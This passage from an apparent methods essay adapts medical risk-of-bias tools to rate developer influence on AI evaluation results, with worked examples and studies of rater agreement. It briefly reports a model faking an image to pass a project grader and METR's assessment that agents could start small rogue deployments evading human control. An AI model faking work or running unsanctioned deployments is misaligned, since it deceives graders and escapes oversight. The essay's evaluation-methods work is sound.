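| 7. Removals explained | Not applicable | Probably yes | Not applicable |
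| 8. Enough access and time | Probably yes | Not rated | Yes |
| 9. Version and settings identified | Yes | Not rated | Yes |
| 10. Claim stays within the test | Yes | Not rated | Yes |
| **Rating** | Some concerns | High risk for its reassuring conclusion, low for its alarming one | Some concerns |

### Fable 5.2 on the Remote Labor Index

Anthropic's November table reports Remote Labor Index scores of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and 20.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic therefore claims that Fable 5.2 completes about twice as many freelance projects to an acceptable standard. A sceptical reader might dismiss this immediately, because Anthropic is advertising its own model over a rival's.

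But the scores don't seem to come from Anthropic. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* says that Scale Labs, its partner in creating the benchmark, runs the human grading. Before Fable 5.2 was added, the ranking on the Scale Labs website listed Astra at 20.83% and Anthropic's Opus 5.5 at 21.25%, which match Anthropic's figures after rounding. Welingelichte Kringen's *Gaat AI al het thuiswerk overnemen?* (2026) reports that Fable 5.2 was at 41.3% in the benchmark's own ranking of 10 November, the day after Anthropic's announcement. The answer to question 1 is only "probably yes" because it is less clear who ran Fable 5.2 to produce the work the graders saw.

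Scores on this benchmark depend heavily on who grades. When the Center for AI Safety tried an automated judge, GPT-5.5 scored 17.9%, compared with 6.25% from human graders. In one project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to fake a picture of a bathroom design, and a judge would have had to open the 3D model to notice. A developer that graded its own model with such a judge could more than double the model's score without intending to cheat.

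Question 2 is harder to answer. Fable 5.2's score is labelled "High effort", while Anthropic's other scores are for each model's highest available effort unless marked otherwise. A lower setting would normally reduce Fable 5.2's score, but a rater can't tell whether anyone tried several settings and kept the best. Scale Labs ranks a model only the first time its developer encounters the prompts. That should limit repeated attempts, but Anthropic already had several models on this ranking, so it's unclear how the rule applied to a new one.

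It is also unclear whether Anthropic pays Scale or the Center for AI Safety. Meta, which competes with Anthropic and OpenAI, bought 49% of Scale in 2025, but this gives Scale no obvious reason to favour Anthropic. Anthropic didn't choose the graders, since the same organisations handle every model on the benchmark.

According to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, 230 of the 240 projects are private and only those count towards the ranking. But the ten public projects may count too, because one of the published percentages, 20.83%, is exactly 50 projects out of 240 and doesn't match any whole number out of 230. Even if Fable 5.2 had succeeded on all ten and Astra had failed them all, those projects would explain only about four points of the 20-point gap.

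Chance is also unlikely to explain the difference. Scale publishes no confidence interval, but with 240 projects the standard error of the difference is about four points. Missing projects made little difference in an earlier round. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* reports a score of 16.1% for Fable 5, from when graders could evaluate only 218 projects, and the Center for AI Safety's page lists 15.8%.

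But the models may have had different budgets. In July the testers allowed Fable 5 $150 per project and other models $50, because Fable's tokens cost more and they wanted most projects to finish. If they did something similar in November, some of the gap might reflect extra spending. The testers appear to have made this choice themselves, so it belongs under elicitation and doesn't affect the rating here.

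The claim also describes the product that customers can buy. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) says the two are the same underlying model, with stronger safeguards on Fable. The table's Remote Labor Index score is for Fable with its safeguards on. The answer to question 10 is therefore "yes" for the comparison in the table, but not for a claim that AI can do 41% of all remote work, because the benchmark leaves out jobs such as customer service.

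The two gaps, on possible selection and on payment, lead to "some concerns". Scale could probably improve this to "low" by confirming that it graded only one planned run and that Anthropic supplied less than 10% of Scale's income. The robotics row of the same table would be high risk unless Anthropic has published a plan or a full list of runs. Anthropic ran RoboDojo Sim internally and reports 64.9% for Fable 5.2 and 29.8% for Astra. Fable 5.2 may be twice as good at controlling simulated robots, but readers have to rely on Anthropic's own report much more than they do for the result Scale graded.

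### METR's Frontier Risk Report

Early in 2026, METR assessed whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that the agents plausibly could start small ones but couldn't make them highly robust against attempts to stop them. METR takes no money from AI companies, and it openly described the weaknesses of its arrangement. Most readers would probably trust this report more than a table in a product announcement.

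Its terms were nevertheless quite favourable to the companies. The METR report explains that METR wrote a private report for each company, which then approved what non-public information METR could disclose. METR didn't need approval for the public report as a whole, which was an improvement on earlier arrangements that required it for certain reports. A rater who read only that far would answer "yes" to question 6.

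But a company could leave the project silently at any time before it approved the use of its information. A company that disliked its private report could therefore block the findings about itself, and readers wouldn't know it had taken part. There is no sign that any company left, but the public report would look the same if a fifth company had.

METR also needed to stay on good terms with the companies. It set a fairly high bar for pushing back on redactions, and it tried not to invite obvious comparisons between companies. It sometimes left out an unflattering claim that it couldn't solidly defend and that wasn't particularly relevant to its main assessment. METR lists these decisions among the effects of its working relationships, although leaving out a claim one can't defend is normal good practice.

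The answer to question 7 is "probably yes", because METR stated that it had noted every redaction important to its conclusions. It didn't list smaller removals, some of which it called interesting. On payment, a rater would need to know whether the free access and tokens that METR receives are worth more than 10% of its income.

All these pressures would make the companies look safer. They can't explain METR's conclusion that agents could start small rogue deployments, so the rater sets those answers aside and rates this conclusion low risk on the engagement questions. The conclusion that the agents couldn't make such deployments highly robust is high risk, because the companies would have liked it and each could have blocked evidence against it.

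The reassuring conclusion may still be right. METR had access to each company's most capable internal models, including their unedited reasoning, and it stands by what it wrote. If METR could confirm that no company had left, a rater could reasonably override the rating to "some concerns".

METR gets a high-risk rating because it disclosed the exit option. An evaluator that kept quiet about the same term might get only "no information" at first, which may seem unfair to METR. But once the rater asked, a refusal by the developer would count as "no" and lead to the same high-risk rating.

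### Fable 5.1 on the Artificial Analysis index

On 1 September 2026, the testing company Artificial Analysis (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.1 a score of 66 on its Intelligence Index, which combines scores from several benchmarks. It was the highest score the company had measured, ahead of 61 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A quick rating would be "low risk", because PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* calls the index an independent scorecard and anyone could use Fable 5.1 after its release.

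However, Artificial Analysis had tested the model before release and wrote that it had "supported Anthropic" in doing so. It had done the same for an earlier model, according to Artificial Analysis' *Opus 5* (2026). The wording doesn't make clear whether Anthropic paid. Even if it didn't, early access is valuable because it lets a testing company publish on launch day, when most people are looking for scores. A harsh tester might worry about losing that access.

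The company also has outside investors. *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, discloses that Andrew Ng, who founded DeepLearning.AI, is an investor in Artificial Analysis. His investment is worth recording, but it doesn't show that any developer has influence. To answer question 3, a rater would need to know how much of Artificial Analysis's income comes from Anthropic and its competitors.

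The dependence on early access is less worrying than it would be for a private test. Artificial Analysis gives every model the same set of benchmarks, so it can't easily choose the ones that suit Anthropic. Others can repeat much of the work now that the model is public, and Artificial Analysis could also have tested Fable 5.1 after launch without Anthropic's help. The answer to question 5 is "probably no" because Artificial Analysis has used some benchmarks with public questions, which developers can train for.

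Artificial Analysis was unusually clear about safeguards. When Fable 5.1's safeguards flagged a request, an older Claude model answered instead, producing about 4% of the output. The score is therefore for the product with this fallback enabled, not Fable 5.1 alone.

*Claude's Benchmark Problems* describes the same difficulty with the earlier Fable 5. Testers could let an older model answer the flagged questions or count them as failures. Artificial Analysis recorded a switch to the older model on about 8% of tasks. If every task had counted equally, counting these as failures could have lowered Fable 5's score by up to eight points, more than the one point that separated it from GPT-5.6 Sol in July.

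A rater also needs to record the score's date. Between July and September, the published scores of Opus 5, Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol rose by two points each, which suggests the index had changed. In November, Fable 5.2 took first place with 65, a point below Fable 5.1's score in September. A reader who compared those two scores might conclude that the newer model was worse.

The result gets "some concerns" because information about income is missing and the questions are public. An independent team could resolve the first problem by replicating the result, but it would need new questions to resolve the second.

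A different test by an outside group shows that the rating depends on the claim. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that Epoch AI tried six models on tasks from its own work and found that none met the standard it expects of employees. Epoch has worked for several developers, but those developers would have preferred the opposite result, so a rater can set that connection aside. Epoch might have had a reason to be strict, since it was judging whether a model could do its own staff's jobs, but a rater would consider that under the measurement domain because it has nothing to do with developers or sponsors.

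## Whether raters would agree and whether ratings would predict error

A careful rating based on the ten questions can still be useless if another rater would read the same system card and answer differently, or if the scores that raters agree are high risk turn out to be as accurate as the others. Medical researchers have checked their own risk-of-bias tools for both problems.

### Agreement beyond chance

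Two raters who guess will sometimes agree, so the percentage of matching ratings makes a tool look more reliable than it is. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

If two raters agree on 70% of results when chance alone would give 50%, kappa is (0.7 − 0.5) ÷ (1 − 0.5), or 0.4. Perfect agreement gives 1, guessing gives about 0, and agreement below chance gives a negative number.

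Chance agreement is higher when raters give most studies the same rating, so the same percentage agreement can produce different kappas. In *Agreement between the Cochrane risk of bias tool and Physiotherapy Evidence Database*, pairs of reviews agreed on 66.7% of their shared trials for each of two items, but kappa was 0.45 for one item and 0.31 for the other.

Raters have agreed poorly when using RoB 2, although Sterne and colleagues designed it partly to be more reliable than the older tool. Minozzi, Cinquini and colleagues (2020), in *The revised Cochrane risk of bias tool for randomized trials (RoB 2)*, had four experienced raters apply it to 70 trials. Kappa was 0.16 for the overall rating. For single domains it ranged from 0.04, for one version of the domain on deviations from the intended treatment, to 0.45 for randomisation.

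Agreement between raters using the older Cochrane tool varies widely. Könsgen, Barcot and colleagues (2020), in *Inter-review agreement of risk-of-bias judgments varied in Cochrane reviews*, compared tobacco reviews that included the same trials and found kappas from 0.15 for missing outcome data to 0.63 for random ordering. *Poor Reliability between Cochrane Reviewers and Blinded External Reviewers* reports a kappa of 0.02 for overall ratings of physical therapy trials, barely better than chance. For 45 of the 108 trials, the Cochrane authors chose "high risk" and the outside raters chose "unclear".

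Written instructions can help raters agree. In *Reliability of the revised Cochrane risk-of-bias tool for randomised trials (RoB2)* (Minozzi, Dwan and colleagues, 2022), four raters practised on five trials of cannabis for multiple sclerosis and got a kappa of −0.15. They then wrote instructions on how to answer each question for that review. Kappa rose to 0.11 on those five trials and reached 0.42 on the other 11. The practice and writing took about 40 hours, but the average rating time fell from 168.5 to 41 minutes per study.

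Training can also produce agreement without accuracy. In *Effect of standardized training on the reliability*, da Costa, Beckett and colleagues randomly assigned two doctoral students to about eight hours of training with detailed instructions, and two others to a one-hour lecture. The trained pair's kappas with each other ranged from 0.93 to 1.00 across the items, compared with 0 to 0.38 for the other pair. The trained pair's kappas with two experienced raters were lower, from 0.41 to 0.90. The trained students agreed perfectly with each other on whether the people measuring outcomes knew which treatment each patient got, but their kappa with the experienced raters on that item was 0.41. The study had only one pair in each group, so it can't show how well such training works in general.

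### Agreement when the contract is secret

Medical raters disagree mostly about how to interpret missing details. In *Disagreements in risk of bias assessment for randomised controlled trials*, Bertizzolo, Bossuyt and colleagues (2019) compared ratings of 1,604 trials that more than one Cochrane review had assessed. Agreement ranged from 57% on missing outcome data to 81% on random ordering. A closer look at half of the trials showed that disagreements usually arose because reviewers interpreted the same information differently. For random ordering, 83% of these differences in interpretation came from vague reporting. If an article said only that the trial was "randomised", some reviewers trusted it and others didn't.

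Raters of AI evaluations would face the same difficulty with publication clauses. Suppose three raters read in a report that the developer "reviewed a draft". One thinks the developer had a right to comment, another suspects it had a right to change the wording, and the third answers "no information". Under the decision rule, these answers can lead to three different ratings.

Missing details are common even in medicine, where reporting standards are older. Jørgensen and colleagues found that 89% of the 1,242 trials in 100 Cochrane reviews had at least one "unclear" judgement, and only 6% were low risk in every standard domain. Developers rarely publish their contracts with evaluators, so a domain that depends on those contracts would probably have a higher share of "no information" answers.

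If nearly every answer is "no information", raters can agree most of the time and still tell readers very little. If two raters each give that answer for 90% of results, chance agreement is 82% (0.9² + 0.1²), so 84% agreement gives a kappa of only 0.11. Similarly, in *Large Language Model–Assisted Risk-of-Bias Assessment in Randomized Controlled Trials*, the articles on 20 trials gave so little information about whether patients had followed their treatment that two separate sets of human raters called all 20 high risk. The raters agreed completely, but their ratings couldn't distinguish good trials from bad ones.

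Asking the developer for the missing fact would raise agreement, provided that raters publish the reply. Bertizzolo and colleagues traced 24% of the disagreements about random ordering to reviewers having different information, usually because one team had contacted a trial's authors. Changing "no information" to "no" when the developer doesn't reply would also raise agreement, but only because raters would be following the same rule.

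*Development of ROBUST-RCT* (Wang, Keitz and colleagues, 2025) gives criteria for deciding whether an item belongs in a risk-of-bias tool for trials. The criteria include that studies commonly report the necessary information, that non-experts find the judgement easy, and that there is evidence the problem affects results. Developer influence currently fails the first and may fail the second. Wang and colleagues treat no single criterion as essential, but they dropped one core item after four of the first five junior reviewers who tried it got it wrong.

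The ten questions need a similar trial. Four raters could rate 60 results from public documents, then rate them again after reading the contracts in confidence. If kappa rose sharply the second time, secrecy would be the main problem, but if it stayed low, the questions would need rewriting. *Real‐world evaluation of interconsensus agreement of risk of bias tools* (Saadi, Hasan and colleagues, 2024) compares existing ratings of studies that appear in several reviews, which takes less work. This method would work for AI only after several groups had rated the same evaluations.

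### How medicine checks ratings against results

Even perfect agreement among raters wouldn't show that high-risk results are less accurate. Medical researchers test for this by comparing high-risk trials with others in the same meta-analysis. These trials study similar treatments and the same outcome, so if the high-risk ones consistently show larger benefits, bias is a plausible reason.

*Association Between Risk-of-Bias Assessments and Results of Randomized Trials in Cochrane Reviews* (Savović, Turner and colleagues, 2017) compared the results of trials rated "high" or "unclear" for risk of bias with those of trials rated "low", using 2,443 trials in 228 meta-analyses. A ratio below 1 means that trials rated "high" or "unclear" showed larger benefits.

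| Domain | Ratio of odds ratios | 95% credible interval |
|---|---|---|
| Random ordering | 0.91 | 0.86 to 0.98 |
| Hiding the order from recruiters | 0.92 | 0.86 to 0.98 |
| Blinding | 0.87 | 0.80 to 0.93 |
| Missing outcome data | 0.98 | 0.92 to 1.05 |

Three of the four domains therefore predicted an exaggeration of roughly 10%. Only blinding still had a clear effect after the researchers adjusted for the other domains. Blinding was also the only domain with a clear effect when they grouped "unclear" with "low" instead, though few trials were rated "high" for the two randomisation domains.

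Savović and colleagues think that inconsistent ratings may have diluted their results. An earlier study that used trained raters found slightly larger effects. Small samples also make bias harder to detect. *Quantifying Bias in Randomized Controlled Trials in Child Health*, with 287 trials, found no significant difference for any domain, which could mean that there was no bias or that there were too few trials to detect it.

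Lack of blinding also made results less predictable for subjective outcomes such as pain. This matters for AI because a developer may want a hacking score to be low in one case and impressively high in another. Errors in opposite directions could cancel out on average even if many scores were wrong, so a study of AI ratings should measure the spread of the errors as well as their average.

### An equivalent study for AI

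In an AI version, the treatment and outcome would become the model version and the test. Researchers would collect scores for the same version on the same tasks from testers who worked under different conditions of influence. Raters would answer the ten questions for each score without seeing the other scores. The researchers would then fit this model:

score = usual level for that model version and test + *b* × (1 if high risk, 0 if low risk) + *c* × elicitation effort + random error

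They would express each score so that higher is better for the developer. If the developer wants a low hacking score, for example, they would use the percentage of tasks that the model failed. A positive *b* would then mean that results at high risk of bias favour the developer, and the size of *b* would be the average bias in percentage points.

AI has an advantage over medicine in testing whether ratings predict error, because testers can rerun the same checkpoint, whereas doctors can't treat the same patients twice from the same starting point. But suitable pairs of scores are hard to find. In the Evaluation Cards database, few models had scores from more than one party on the same benchmark, and where they did, the developers' scores lacked the settings that researchers would need to adjust for elicitation. Most public comparisons also cover useful abilities rather than dangerous ones.

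The number of pairs needed depends on the size of the bias. Suppose each pair has one high-risk and one low-risk score on the forty hacking tasks, and the model has a 20% chance of solving each task. By chance alone, the difference between the two scores would have a standard deviation of about nine percentage points. Differences between the teams might raise this to 12. The table shows roughly how many pairs would give an 80% chance of detecting the bias at the usual 5% significance level.

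| Average bias | Pairs needed if the ratings are right | Pairs needed if raters reverse one pair in five |
|---|---|---|
| 1 task (2.5 points) | 181 | 517 |
| 2 tasks (5 points) | 46 | 140 |
| 3 tasks (7.5 points) | 21 | 70 |

Each pair reversed by a rating mistake hides some of the bias, so it makes sense to test agreement first. The figures in the table also hold only if the pairs are independent. Forty-six pairs from three developers would provide less information than 46 from different developers, and only a few companies build the most advanced models.

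A simpler study could follow claims that a model cannot do something. Researchers would rate 100 such claims, have independent teams retest all of them for a year with the same budget for each claim, and count how many the teams disprove. If the teams disproved 15 of 50 high-risk claims and five of 50 low-risk ones, that would be evidence that the ratings predict error. Equal budgets are essential because sceptics would otherwise spend more effort on the claims rated high-risk.

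### Separating influence from skill

Developers usually know their models better than outsiders do, which could hide or exaggerate the bias the study is looking for. Suppose a developer's skill adds three solved hacking tasks and its wish for a low score removes three. A less skilled outside team would then get the same score, and the rating would look useless even though the developer's incentives had changed the result. On a coding benchmark, skill and incentives both raise the developer's score, so the rating would seem to predict error better than it does.

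Adjusting for elicitation effort only partly solves this problem. Prompt quality is hard to record, unlike the number of attempts or the token budget. Some adjustments would also remove the effect under study. If an outside team made only ten attempts at each task because the developer gave it only a week, adjusting for the number of attempts would remove the effect of the developer's time limit. Researchers should adjust only for differences that the developer or sponsor didn't cause.

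An experiment could separate the two more cleanly. Twenty evaluation teams could each test two models of similar ability, with the same tools and budget. For one model, chosen at random, a company with a stake in the score would pay the team and decide whether to hire it again. For the other, a neutral fund would pay a fixed fee. Each team would be compared with itself, so differences in skill between teams wouldn't distort the result. The chance of being hired again would have to be real, since evaluators may not respond to a pretend one.

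This would be expensive and would cover only payment and selection. It wouldn't measure what happens when a developer tests its own model and publishes one run out of five. Researchers would need the developer's logs to measure that.

### Gaming and misuse

Developers could satisfy the questions without reducing the bias. For example, a developer could run the hacking test privately twenty times, find the settings that give a low score, and then register a plan to run it once with those settings. The rater would see a dated plan that the developer had followed. An outside body could make this harder by supplying new tasks after registration. A developer could also pay the evaluator through a foundation that isn't formally part of the company, which would keep the evaluator's declared income from the developer under 10%.

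No fixed list of questions can anticipate every trick, but an independent team could check whether the list still works by repeating a random sample of results rated low-risk each year. If those results had become as unreliable as the high-risk ones, developers would probably have learned to satisfy the questions without reducing the bias. Outright fraud is a separate problem, which Wang and colleagues deliberately left out of their tool.

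Another objection is that the rating penalizes evaluators for cooperating with developers. METR's Frontier Risk Report got a high-risk rating for its reassuring conclusion because of terms METR had accepted in exchange for access to the companies. But an outsider who had accepted no terms would usually get a high-risk rating for a reassuring claim about a dangerous ability too, because of limited access. And METR's alarming conclusion got a low-risk rating despite those terms.

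If funders or journalists treat "high risk" as "worthless", evaluators may give up inside access to protect their ratings. Jørgensen and colleagues collected one comment that medical studies at high risk of bias may still offer valuable knowledge. The same is true of a report based on a company's internal records, which may be the best evidence available. Publishing the depth of access beside the rating would help readers see that value.

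A rating could also become a substitute for reading the evaluation. Jefferson and colleagues complained that the older Cochrane tool "lends itself to a checklist approach", in which reviewers look for each feature and stop thinking once they find it. They thought its strength was the critical assessment it encouraged, not the final judgements. Reviewers often do little with those judgements. In 70 of the 100 Cochrane reviews, the reviewers planned to check whether their conclusions changed with the risk of bias, but they did so in only 19. When they didn't, it was often because they had too few trials or too few low-risk ones.

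Reviewers also often rate whole studies when they should rate single outcomes. *Assessment of Risk of Bias in Randomized Trials Using RoB 2* (D'Souza, Macdowall and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey of 267 reviews in which 81.7% made this mistake. In AI, it would give both of METR's conclusions the same rating. A published rating should therefore always come with the exact claim it applies to, the ten answers and the passages that support them, so that readers can challenge the rater. Developers shouldn't display the rating alone on a product page to promote a model.

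Raters have interests too. A rater may work for a competing evaluator, hope for a job at the developer, or have spent years warning that AI is dangerous. When information is missing, "probably yes" and "probably no" may both be defensible, so these interests can influence the answer. Two raters with opposing interests could answer separately, publish their disagreements, and declare their income and ties. Someone other than the tool's designers should also test it. *Common challenges and suggestions for risk of bias tool development* (Tomlinson, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) found 13 evaluations of leading medical tools, none of them by the tools' developers.

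### Language models as raters

Language models could make rating much less work, which matters when one system card contains dozens of results. *Human Versus Artificial Intelligence* (Taneri, 2025) compared GPT-4o's RoB 2 ratings of 84 trials with Cochrane authors' ratings. Weighted kappa, which gives partial credit for near misses, was 0.51 for the overall rating. GPT-4o gave a high-risk rating to 21 of the 27 trials that the Cochrane authors had rated high risk, but also to 19 of the 52 that they had rated "some concerns".

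The figure of 0.51 isn't comparable with the 0.16 that Minozzi's human raters achieved, because partial credit raises kappa and Taneri compared GPT-4o with ratings that Cochrane teams had already agreed on. Also, 60 of the 84 trials came from a single review of exercise for Parkinson's disease. Taneri ran the test in January 2025, and current models would probably do better.

GPT-4o did worst on selection of the reported result, with a kappa of 0.20. Rating that domain often requires a plan that the published article doesn't contain. Much of a developer-influence rating also depends on unpublished documents, such as contracts, and a better model wouldn't solve that problem. A model could still save raters time by finding the relevant passages in a long system card, or by flagging two tables that give different scores for the same test.

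Two runs of the same model might agree very closely, but they would probably share the same mistakes, as da Costa's trained students may have done. The model may also be rating its own developer's evaluation. Using models from several companies would reduce that conflict, but it would not prevent a newer kind of gaming, in which a developer with access to the same AI rater keeps rewording its system card until the rating improves, without changing the test. A human would then need to check a random sample of the favourable ratings against the underlying records.
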